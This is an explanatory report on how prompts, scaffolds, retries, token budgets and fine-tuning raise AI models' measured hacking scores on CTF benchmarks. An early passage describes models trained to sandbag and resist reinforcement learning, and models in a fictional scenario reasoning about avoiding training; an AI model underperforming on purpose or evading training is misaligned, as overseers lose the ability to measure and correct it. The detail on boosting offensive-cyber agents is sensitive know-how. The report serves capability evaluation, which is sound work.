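Testers can check an elicitation method on a model whose hidden skill they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues designed such a test in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). Testers train a model to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password, then measure its full skill using the password. They then apply the elicitation method without the password and compare the two scores.

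In *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities*, Braun, Jang and colleagues write that reinforcement learning had mixed success in this study and in a related one that tried to suppress a hidden behaviour.

Braun and colleagues then tested a harder case, in which a model learns to resist reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, to do badly on multiple-choice biology questions. One version learned to pick a wrong answer and another to pick the shortest answer. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

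The version that picked wrong answers soon recovered. The version that picked the shortest answer usually stayed at 25%, the score for guessing among four options. Generating eight answers to each question instead of four sped up recovery overall, but the shortest-answer version recovered in only one case, after about 500 training steps.

The training method compares the model's answers to the same question and strengthens the better ones, so it has nothing to compare if the model always picks the shortest answer. A model that avoids the right answer has to work it out first, so it may be easier to train to answer correctly.

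The researchers repeated the experiment on a task closer to hacking, writing code for graphics processors. A version trained to write plausible but incorrect programs resisted reinforcement learning, while a version that was only told to underperform improved quickly. Braun and colleagues think resistance is easier on this task because a model is unlikely to write a correct program by accident. A model is probably also unlikely to write a working exploit by accident.

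These models were easy to catch because they wrote in their reasoning that they planned to underperform. Braun and colleagues also note that the resistance might not survive supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model correct answers instead of waiting for it to produce them.

Models trained to underperform may differ from models that do so on their own. Braun and colleagues tested ten models available by 2025 for spontaneous underperformance, using a fictional military scenario in which good performance conflicted with the model's goals. In about 10% of the trials, the models reasoned about avoiding training. The scenario was built to provoke this reasoning and the task wasn't hacking, so the rate is weak evidence of how often a model holds back on a CTF.

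Redwood Research points out that a password test can only show whether elicitation recovers a skill that the testers have already seen, because they can't build a test around an ability that nobody has brought out yet.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss a better hacker

Testers of open-weight models have to consider that people will fine-tune them as well as prompt them. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous fine-tuning could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

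The researchers first made a version of the model with almost no refusals. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 264 CTFs from high-school, college and uncategorised contests, including cryptography, reverse engineering, web and binary exploitation challenges. The model had a terminal with security tools and a web browser, with sites containing solutions blocked. For the final test, they held back a set of professional CTFs and five simulated networks, four easy and one medium.

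The trained model did slightly better on the professional CTFs, but the gain was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below OpenAI o3, a closed model from the same year, on every cyber test. On the simulated networks, all the models, including o3, scored 0% unless they received hints.

The researchers then trained the model on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, had it choose the best of several possible next steps, and let it retry whole tasks. None of these methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss level with o3.

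They also estimated how many attempts the model would need for each professional challenge to solve 75% of the set, using the curve

share solved after *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, where *m* = *k*ᵅ

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. If attempts were independent, *α* would be 1. It is smaller when attempts tend to fail for the same reason, so that each retry adds less. The estimate came to 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues call the method naive, but it gives an idea of the scale. Someone searching open-source code on their own computer might be able to make hundreds of attempts, while someone attacking a live system would risk discovery.

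Fine-tuning had a much larger effect in biology than in hacking. On one set of free-response biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, and after fine-tuning it outscored human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and to web browsing. Neither could help much with hacking, because the original model had never refused a task in the cyber tests and the trained model did not use its browser in 74% of the CTF runs. Browsing produced useful information in only 4%.

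Most of the remaining failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long commands would take, made errors using its tools, overlooked hints, abandoned promising approaches and guessed when it should have kept working. Since OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily on long tasks of this kind, the researchers weren't surprised that training on 264 more challenges made little difference.

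These failures would also hurt the model on long programming tasks, so they aren't evidence of a weakness specific to hacking. The study reports CTF scores by difficulty and not by skill, so we can't tell from it whether some hacking skills lag behind others.

The lack of improvement is strong evidence of the model's limits only if Redwood Research's conditions hold. They largely hold for the CTFs, because the training and test tasks were of the same kind and a captured flag is a clear signal of success. The simulated network tasks were much longer than the training tasks and required several linked steps, so a 0% score there is weaker evidence that better training would also have failed. Wallace and colleagues warn that their training set was small and contained no real, previously unknown flaws, and that more elaborate scaffolds might have raised the scores.

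According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" level for cyber risk, at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but a result below "High" isn't surprising for a model of that time. GPT-5.5, released less than a year later, passed nearly all of OpenAI's network scenarios, a large advance that came from a new model rather than from better elicitation of an old one.

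### What less than $36 of computing can add

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a team led by Princeton University (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) asked a similar question about an attacker with very little money. They limited themselves to eight hours on one high-end graphics processor and allowed no outside help, such as a stronger model or published solutions. Renting the processor for that long would cost less than $36.

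Their agent used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, in a scaffold built for CTFs. The researchers tested it mainly on 36 tasks from picoCTF, a high-school contest, and kept 54 others for training and development. The original agent solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt of up to 20 steps.

Wei and colleagues tried five ways of improving the model. They let it retry tasks, gave it more steps, had it write notes on each failure to add to the next prompt, fine-tuned it on its own successful solutions, and had it redesign how the scaffold used it. The table shows the average number of test tasks that stayed unsolved.

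| Change to the agent | Attempts per task | Unsolved by the original agent in one attempt | Unsolved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with notes on earlier failures | 10 | 16.2 of 36 | 6.7 |
| Retries with the same prompt | 10 | 15.1 of 36 | 7.0 |
| Redesigned scaffold, after two rounds | 1 | 16.2 of 36 | 13.2 |
| 30 steps instead of 20 | 1 | 16.2 of 36 | 15.1 |
| Fine-tuning on its own solutions, five passes | 1 | 16.2 of 36 | 16.8 |

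The retries with notes produced the study's headline result, a relative improvement of more than 40%. The rise was 23 percentage points, from 58% of the tasks to about 81%.

Most of that gain seems to come from having ten attempts instead of one. After ten attempts, only 0.3 fewer tasks remained unsolved with the notes than with plain retries. That difference is smaller than the gap between the two estimates for the original agent, 16.2 and 15.1. But results were consistently better with the notes from the second attempt on, so the notes probably helped a little.

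Fine-tuning did worse than either. The model trained on 33 of its own successful runs, which took about seven of the eight hours and left little time for retries. Wei and colleagues report that five passes through these runs made the model better on the test tasks, whatever the number of attempts. But their count of failures rose slightly, from 16.2 to 16.8, a difference small enough to be noise. After ten passes, the model got stuck repeating one command in 1.8 tasks per run, instead of 0.9.

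The model produced the 33 runs itself, so they contained only techniques it could already use. A large gain from fine-tuning on them would have been good evidence of skill that prompting had missed. The gain was small or absent, but 33 runs is very little to train on, so the result doesn't rule out hidden skill.

The original agent failed 16.2 tasks in an average run. It ran out of steps on 7.3 of them and filled up the model's working memory on 3.7. On another 2.9, the model wrote commands in a format that the scaffold couldn't read. It submitted wrong flags on 1.3, kept repeating itself on 0.9, and failed for other reasons on 0.1.

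Unreadable commands are failures that have nothing to do with hacking skill. Ten attempts nearly eliminated them, with or without the notes, and the redesigned scaffold eliminated them completely. But the redesign also left more tasks unsolved for lack of steps, 9.4 instead of 7.3, so some runs that would have failed on unreadable commands ran out of steps instead.

The same agent did far worse on harder tasks. On 200 college-level CTFs, it solved about five in a single attempt of 10 steps and about seven with 30 steps. On the 40 Cybench challenges, the same increase in steps raised the number solved from 2.0 to 2.5. Retries raised both scores, but extra steps alone added very few solves. Elicitation helped most on tasks the model could already solve some of the time.

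Retries also need a target that the attacker can reset, such as a program running on the attacker's own computer. A login page may lock the account after several wrong guesses. Wei and colleagues therefore argue for testing the two situations separately, and count only one attempt when the target can't be reset.

Qwen2.5-Coder is an old and fairly weak model by 2026 standards, and the picoCTF tasks are easy, so the study is limited evidence of how much a current model would gain. It is better evidence that testers should allow retries until the score stops rising.

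### Skill that was never there

Neither prompting nor a small amount of fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model lacks. *Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen coding models whose refusals were almost gone. It found that the smallest model put a requested security flaw into safe code in 25% to 48% of cases, compared with 88% to 97% for a model nearly five times its size.

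Developers can also try to keep an ability out of a model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company Reflection excluded offensive hacking material, such as exploit collections, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' methods, from the training data of its open-weight model Beam. It also trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests.

Reflection tested Beam on 50 CTFs from Irregular, with up to 1,000 commands for each. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but did not solve the only expert one. It solved the second-highest number of hard challenges among the open-weight models compared, although no model solved more than six of the 14. It beat the other Western models but not the best open-weight models overall.

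The exclusions didn't leave Beam far behind its competitors, but these scores can't show whether the exclusions had any effect. Testing that would take a second model with the same training plus the excluded material. Other factors, such as the scaffold, could also have lowered the score. Reflection used a general scaffold that it hadn't tuned for security work, and it thinks a stronger one could raise the result materially.

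Beam missed five of the easy challenges but did better than most models on the hard ones. Most of the other models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges. A general lack of skill would normally show up more on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Beam may have refused some easy challenges, or those challenges may have needed the material that Reflection left out, since the suite includes malware and evasion tasks. The pattern could also be chance, because each of the two tiers has only 14 challenges.

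It isn't clear when in training Reflection removed the material. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words of text and code. Reflection mentions filtering out duplicates, personal data and sexual content at this stage, but defers filters for particular kinds of harm until future models. If it excluded the material only from later stages, Beam's pretraining data may have included text about many exploits.

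Removing only part of the data on a topic from pretraining may do little to reduce a model's skill in it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology datasets in the pretraining data by about half. Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and OpenAI o4-mini, which had no such cut, not to refuse. The two models then did about equally well on biology tests, in line with their similar general ability.

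Excluding the relevant training data could be even harder for hacking, because a model learns much of what it needs from ordinary code, which developers want it to handle well. Finding a bug draws on the same knowledge as fixing one. Writing an exploit relies more on specialised techniques, so leaving out exploit collections might make exploit writing lag further behind bug finding. That lag would be real in the released model, and no prompt would remove it. But Beam's weights are public, so anyone with the missing material could train the model on it. A higher score after that would come from new learning rather than from skill that Reflection's test had missed.

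## How much do better tools, prompts and larger budgets add?

Better tools, better prompts and larger budgets have added anywhere from almost nothing to more than 60 percentage points to a model's score. The gain depends on how well testers had equipped the model before and on how close the tasks were to what it could already do. Most studies report only a combined score for all hacking tasks, so they show that earlier scores were too low but not whether exploit development gained more than other skills.

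### What testers can change

Testers can raise a score without retraining the model in several ways, and each fixes a different kind of failure.

| What testers change | How it works | Failure it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and planning | The model writes out its reasoning before each command, or makes a plan and revises it partway. | It acts on its first idea. |
| Tools | Testers install the software a human expert would use. | It knows what to do but can't do it. |
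| Repeated attempts | The model starts again from scratch. | It took a wrong turn early. |
| Token, time or money budget | The model works longer on one attempt. | The attempt ended too soon. |
| Several agents | Different scaffolds or models try the same task and may share notes. | Each misses tasks that another would solve. |

An agent may be unable to use a tool even when it is installed. Many scaffolds send a command, wait for it to finish and then show the model the output. This fails with a debugger, which pauses another program and shows what is in its memory. The debugger doesn't finish but waits for its next instruction, so the agent gets stuck until the time limit. Interactive tools avoid this by keeping the session open so the model can send more commands.

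Long attempts have a similar problem, because the transcript outgrows the model's context window. AISI's scaffold replaces the earlier parts with a summary, a step called compaction.

Testers also have to decide how to divide a token budget. They can use 50 million tokens on one long attempt or on 20 attempts of 2.5 million each, which AISI's *More compute, more capability* calls serial and parallel spending. Only the long attempt can finish a task that takes 10 million tokens, but short attempts work better if the model often commits to a bad approach early on. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the model's changes to its environment persist, as they usually do in hacking tasks, but that comparison covered programming and maths, not hacking.

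### InterCode-CTF, a benchmark that models seemed to fail

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 tasks from picoCTF, a high-school contest. In the original 2023 study, GPT-4 solved 40 of them. In 2024, Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 tasks that Google DeepMind tested it on. Later that year EnIGMA, a scaffold with an interactive debugger and a tool for connecting to remote servers, solved 72 of the 100.

Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, collected these scores and then beat them with a simpler agent that had no interactive tools. It solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%). They had left out 15 other tasks, mostly because those relied on websites that were no longer available. If all 72 tasks that EnIGMA solved were among the remaining 85, it would score 85% on them, so the simpler agent's lead may be about 11 points rather than 23.

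These agents also used different models, so comparing them mixes the effect of better elicitation with that of better models. The runs in which Turtayev and colleagues used only GPT-4o give a cleaner comparison. They started with the benchmark's own scaffold, which allowed 10 commands, showed the model only the last five and cut each output to 500 characters. GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt and 43 with ten.

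The researchers then showed the model its full history and installed the tools and packages it had been trying to use. They had it write out its reasoning before each command and make a plan partway through. They also used a feature that forces the model to write commands in a format the scaffold can read. With five attempts of up to 30 turns, where a turn is one command and its result, GPT-4o solved 79 tasks, raising its score from 31% to 93%.

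With the original scaffold, even the ranking was misleading. GPT-4o looked weaker at hacking than the older GPT-4, which solved 40 tasks with one attempt at each.

Turtayev and colleagues tested which changes mattered by varying one thing at a time in their best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview for planning and GPT-4o for everything else.

| Change to the best agent | Solved out of 85 |
|---|---|
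| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o makes the plans | 79 |
| No planning | 78 |
| No extra packages | 78 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds instead of five minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Original method of reading the model's commands | 73 |
| Smaller GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

Apart from switching to a smaller model, going back to the original method of reading commands lowered performance the most. Eight tasks depended on whether the software could parse the model's formatting, which has nothing to do with hacking.

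Removing planning, extra packages, the long time limit, the extra turns and the command format reduced the number of tasks solved by 3, 3, 3, 4 and 8 respectively. These losses total 21 tasks, but the best agent was 55 tasks ahead of GPT-4o's first score. Part of the remaining difference comes from things the researchers didn't remove in this test, such as the retries and the fuller history. One change can also make up for the loss of another. An agent with five attempts can recover from a bad start without a plan, so planning looks less useful than it would for an agent with only one attempt.

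Some of the solutions may have come from memory. When Turtayev and colleagues asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, though seven of those tasks may simply have been easy. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark but that most of the improvement was real.

### What more money buys on Cybench

Kassianik and colleagues measured how budget affects current models by rescoring finished Cybench runs. They had allowed $2.10 per attempt, and in the rescoring they counted any attempt that had spent more than $0.80 as a failure.

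| Model | Score at $0.80 | Score at $2.10 | Gain in points | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 10.3 to 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 | 4.3 to 17.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 | 0.0 to 6.0 |

These agents didn't know their budget, so a run with a real $0.80 limit should have gone the same way up to the cutoff. A replay is usually a poor substitute for a new run because a model that knows it has less money might work differently.

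GPT-5.5 gained little from the larger budget because it had already solved nearly everything for less than $0.80. Opus 4.8 gained the most, partly because it costs more to run. In a second run in July, it spent an average of about $0.81 per attempt, compared with $0.36 for GPT-5.5, so the same dollar limit cut off far more of its work. Opus 4.8 trailed GPT-5.5 by 36 points at $0.80 and by 20 points at $2.10.

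DeepSeek V4 Flash made about 145 tool calls per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, and was still solving challenges after 800 calls. A limit on steps would have hurt its results much more than a limit on spending.

DeepSeek V4 Pro gained nothing between the two limits, but only because its original run had stopped at $0.75, so the comparison doesn't measure how a larger budget would affect its performance.

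Limits of this size are still common. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), six models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, attempted 240 challenges with a $3 limit per attempt, and any attempt that exceeded it counted as a failure.

### Why AISI caps its tasks at 2.5 million tokens

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, so testers can calculate it only if the model fails some tasks. AISI says that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The longest task in the suite takes an expert about 12 hours, and if a model nearly always solves even that one, its success rate never falls to 80% within the suite.

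AISI therefore accepts scores that it knows are too low so that it can compare them over time. It also uses a simple scaffold, which lowers the scores further.

The token limit has a large effect. In mid-2026 AISI estimated that raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the strongest models, the horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain because it exceeds the longest task AISI had described in May, so it depends on extrapolating beyond the data.

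The token limit also affects how fast models appear to improve. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At the lower limit, hacking skill seemed to grow about as fast as METR's measure of programming skill, but that match may depend partly on the limit AISI chose.

### What AISI found with larger budgets

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI ran with Irregular in early 2026. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

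The success rate rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled. If *T* is the budget in tokens, then

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂ *T*

where *b* is the gain from one doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. On the same line, reaching 50% would take about 650 million tokens per attempt. The line can't continue forever, since a score can't pass 100%, but it explains why testers rarely find an obvious place to stop.

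AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Each run is affordable, but a good estimate takes several runs of every task for every model.

Larger budgets matter even more on simulated networks. An expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a mock company. No model that AISI tested finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks. In AISI's April tests, with up to 100 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

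### The same model in different scaffolds

In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model, alias2-mini, in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges. Most of them work at Alias Robotics, which made the model and some of the scaffolds, so they aren't neutral. They chose a mid-strength model because a stronger one would have solved the easier challenges in any scaffold.

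| Setup | Solved out of 33 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex CLI | 15 | $1,713 |
| GCAI, a minimal scaffold | 10 | $1,279 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 |
| CAI, which offers a small set of tools | 7 | $727 |
| Claude Code, Codex CLI, GCAI and CAI, results pooled | 17 | $8,841 |
| The same four working at once, without contact | 17 | $7,322 |
| The same four working at once, sharing notes | 19 | $5,480 |

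Changing only the scaffold raised the score from 21% to 45%. Higher spending didn't reliably help, since Claude Code cost three times as much as Codex CLI but solved the same number of tasks.

The benefit of combining scaffolds is less certain. Four scaffolds amount to four attempts at each challenge, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues didn't test whether four attempts with Codex CLI would have done as well. The shared notes also don't clearly explain the rise from 17 to 19. The team solved five challenges that the version without contact did not, but CAI solved three of them without ever reading or writing notes, so luck is a likely explanation for those three.

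Elaborate scaffolds often do no better than plain ones. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues built several specialised agents for 30 web hacking challenges. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, did about as well, solving 19, and struggled with the same kinds of challenge. *Cochise* (2026), which describes a scaffold for testing attacks on networks, says a minimal scaffold is enough for the strongest models, while earlier studies found that smaller models gain from more structure on tasks involving several machines.

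Programming scores depend on the scaffold too. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2% of a set of software engineering tasks in one scaffold and 38.8% in another. Switching scaffolds on the programming test could therefore change GPT-4o's measured subskill lag by about 16 points without any change to the hacking test.

### Do some skills gain more than others?

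InterCode-CTF is one of the few cases with scores broken down by skill. The table compares GPT-4's scores in the original 2023 study with those of the best agent Turtayev and colleagues built.

| Skill | Original study | Best agent in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General skills | 20 of 33 (61%) | 29 of 29 (100%) |
| Reverse engineering | 7 of 27 (26%) | 25 of 26 (96%) |
| Cryptography | 4 of 19 (21%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
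| Forensics (recovering evidence from files) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Web exploitation | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Binary exploitation | 0 of 4 | 1 of 1 |

Reverse engineering and cryptography gained about 70 points each, far more than general skills. Reverse engineering trailed general skills by 35 points in 2023 and by four a year later, so much of the original lag was evidently not a lasting weakness of language models. It is unclear how much elicitation contributed, because the model also changed and some hard or broken tasks dropped out. Scores this close to 100% would also hide any remaining lag.

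Only one binary exploitation task was left, so the table can't show whether EnIGMA's debugger would have helped with memory-safety bugs, where a debugger should be most useful.

Project Naptime, also from 2024, is a better example for those bugs. Google's Project Zero built a new agent for two of Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tests. According to Turtayev and colleagues, scores rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows, a basic kind of memory-safety bug, and from 24% to 76% on more advanced memory corruption, so testers had badly underestimated this skill. But these tests were older and simpler than ExploitGym, where Wang and colleagues also ran some attempts for six hours instead of two.

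Most of the 2026 evidence doesn't break results down by skill. Kassianik and colleagues give one total for all of Cybench, and AISI and Irregular report averages across their suites. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, but doesn't say which skills those tasks test.

AISI's results by task length give indirect evidence that a token cap could create a false lag in exploit development. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's programming tasks, AISI compared the time a human needs with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve the task. Agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The relationship is loose, though. GPT-5.5 solved most of AISI's longest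 tasks at 2.5 million tokens.

There is firmer evidence that larger token budgets help more with hacking than with programming. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points on average on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks. Raising it from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work. The starting limits were already at the top of the range used in published studies, so a bigger budget would add little to the usual programming scores. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

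Comparing an ordinary programming score with a hacking score at 2.5 million tokens exaggerates the lag. Using the same small budget for both may not be fair either, because AISI found that programming scores also rise by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The comparison is fairest when both budgets are large enough that the scores have nearly stopped rising. Similarly, METR (2026) says that a raw score is fine for any test if spending more hardly changes it, but otherwise the measure has to take spending into account.

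### When more budget stops helping

Extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding. For *k* independent attempts, each with a chance *p* of success, the retry curve that OpenAI's researchers used for gpt-oss becomes

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

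If the first row is finding a bug and the second is exploiting it, exploiting lags finding by 27 points after one attempt, 71 after ten and about 5 after 100. A moderate increase in budget can therefore make a real difference in skill look much bigger, while a very large increase can almost hide it. The model completely lacks only the skill in the third row, where more attempts make no difference.

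Until late 2025, according to AISI, most models gained little from more tokens because they lost track of what they had done, couldn't recover from mistakes and planned badly over long stretches. Such a model spends its extra tokens repeating a failed approach or pursuing a false lead. Kassianik and colleagues saw something similar in their defensive test, BOTS v1. When they doubled DeepSeek V4 Flash's budget from $2.10 to $4.20, it made about 11% more tool calls, but its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. They think the extra money often went on more searches after the agent had missed the important clue.

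Irregular suggests looking for this point with the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Some invented figures for 100 attempts at a set of hard tasks, at $0.20 per million tokens, show how it behaves:

| Token limit | Average tokens used | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1.9 million | $38 | 2 | $19 |
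| 10 million | 8 million | $160 | 20 | $8 |
| 50 million | 35 million | $700 | 24 | $29 |

A limit of 2 million tokens ends most attempts too early, while at 50 million most of the extra money goes to runs that will never succeed. The cheapest limit understates the model's full ability, because someone with enough money could get the four extra successes at 50 million.

When a model's score stops rising with more tokens, the model may be stuck or it may have nearly finished the task. On The Last Ones, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview stopped improving before 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its skill early in the attack, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. Whether a model has stopped improving also depends on the definition. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counts a curve as still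 rising if it gains at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or only about 0.3 points for the final doubling.

Even failure in several scaffolds doesn't prove that a skill is missing. Claude Code, Codex CLI, GCAI and CAI all failed 16 challenges when run separately, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe these as a hard ceiling for the model. Mistral Vibe then solved one of them, and the team that shared notes solved at least two. The researchers say that the challenges the team couldn't solve were mostly cryptography and binary exploitation, and that the model itself is probably the limit on those. But their list of the benchmark's categories doesn't include binary exploitation, so it is unclear how many such challenges the model attempted.

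## How much should measured skill be expected to rise after release?

Measured skill can rise a lot on hard tasks that testers first ran with a small budget, and hardly at all on tests the model already nearly passes. Good measurements of the rise are rare because testers seldom score the same model on the same tasks twice. When they do, the developer has sometimes changed the model without changing its name.

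### Why the first score is a lower bound

Testers usually have a model for days or weeks before release. Users then have it for months, some have more money to spend, and new scaffolds and training methods become available. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore advise treating any measurement of a dangerous skill as a lower bound on what the model can do.

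METR (2024) makes the same point in an example protocol for testers. The score should represent what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, rather than what it does on the day of the test. The developer could do that work, or malicious or reckless outsiders could, particularly if they steal the weights.

A good test team can stand in for some of these people. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outmatch any lone attacker and could read the same published methods. But no team can match the whole research community as its methods improve. Redwood Research suggests forecasting the improvement, or rerunning the tests as scaffolds and training methods advance. Rerunning the tests protects people only if the developer can still respond to a bad result, for example by restricting a closed model. The developer of an open-weight model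 can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

### Counting gains in training compute

Eight extra points on a maths test and eight extra points on a programming test may not represent equal progress. Davidson and colleagues converted such gains into a common unit, the extra computing power that a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. They call it the compute-equivalent gain:

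compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ ÷ *C*

Here *C* is the computing power used to train the model, and *C*′ is the computing power needed to train a model that matches the enhanced model's score without the enhancement.

One of their examples concerns a program that rates a model's answers to maths problems and submits the best one. When researchers trained it on feedback about each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer, the score rose by 8 points. Training a model with 200 times as much computing power had added 20 points. If the score rises steadily with each multiplication of computing power, the 8 points were worth

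200^(8/20) ≈ 8

so the better feedback was equivalent to about eight times as much training.

Davidson and colleagues found that matching the gain from most of the enhancements they studied would take more than 5 times the training compute, and matching some would take more than 20 times. The enhancements were cheap to add, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

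The unit is unreliable when extra training barely helps. For one set of maths problems, their method gave a gain of 1.2 million, which they considered implausible. The unit is also undefined for agents on most hacking tasks, because a model without a scaffold can't run commands and no amount of training would let it complete them, so *C*′ doesn't exist. Their examples covered areas such as maths, programming and question answering, but not hacking.

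In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to project these gains forward. They published the work as background for experiments they still planned to run, and warned that it contained a lot of guesswork.

### What METR measured in 2024

METR ran its own experiment, using 195 tasks and agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. GPT-4 succeeded on about 5% of the tasks before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on about 30% with the same simple scaffold. METR puts the difference at 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

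METR then tried to improve the agent itself. It added tools and better prompts, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the 8-point gain wasn't statistically significant.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI abilities, credits METR with showing that elicitation matters much more than model version. METR's claim was weaker. The large gain came from OpenAI's training and only matched the difference between the two models, while METR's own work added much less.

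The 26 points don't measure a rise after release either. They are the gap between a raw model that OpenAI hadn't yet made into a product and an update released three months after launch, so part of the gain came before the public had GPT-4. The 8 points are closer to what outsiders might add, but only two of the 195 tasks were hacking tasks, both rated "Very Easy". METR thought dangerous skills might have more room for improvement, because OpenAI had probably optimised less for them.

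METR's finding that its agents stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task is now badly out of date, because all ten models in AISI's 2026 study were still improving at 50 million.

### Gains measured in months

Because AISI measures hacking skill by the length of task a model can complete, its figures allow a simpler conversion than training compute. If this length doubles every *D* months from one generation of models to the next, an enhancement that raises it from *H*₁ to *H*₂ is worth

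*D* × log₂(*H*₂ ÷ *H*₁) months of progress

When AISI raised its token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, the task length grew 6-fold for one recent model and 7-fold for the strongest ones. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026, those gains equal 12 and 13 months of progress. Someone who uses 20 times as many tokens as the testers may therefore get the skill that the testers would otherwise first see in models released a year later.

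The number of months of progress each gain represents depends on the trend. Newer models have improved faster than AISI's February estimate. If task length doubled every three months, each gain would equal about eight months of progress. The sevenfold gain also depends on an extrapolation.

### The same model scored twice

The ideal way to measure the rise would be to test one unchanged model on the same tasks around its release and again months later. Published records often keep only the newer score. For *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. When OpenAI had published several scores for a model on CVE-Bench, Epoch AI used the most recent. It also changed Claude Opus 4.6's CyberGym score to 74%, to match a note in the Opus 4.7 system card, but did not give the old score or the reason for the change.

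The nearest cases come from studies that ran the same model under two conditions:

| Model and test | First score | Second score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, picoCTF tasks | 58% | About 81% | Ten attempts with notes on failures, instead of one attempt |
| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 31% | 93% | Better scaffold, tools and prompts, and five attempts instead of one |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Cybench | 74.4% | 76.2% | Only the date, June and July 2026 |

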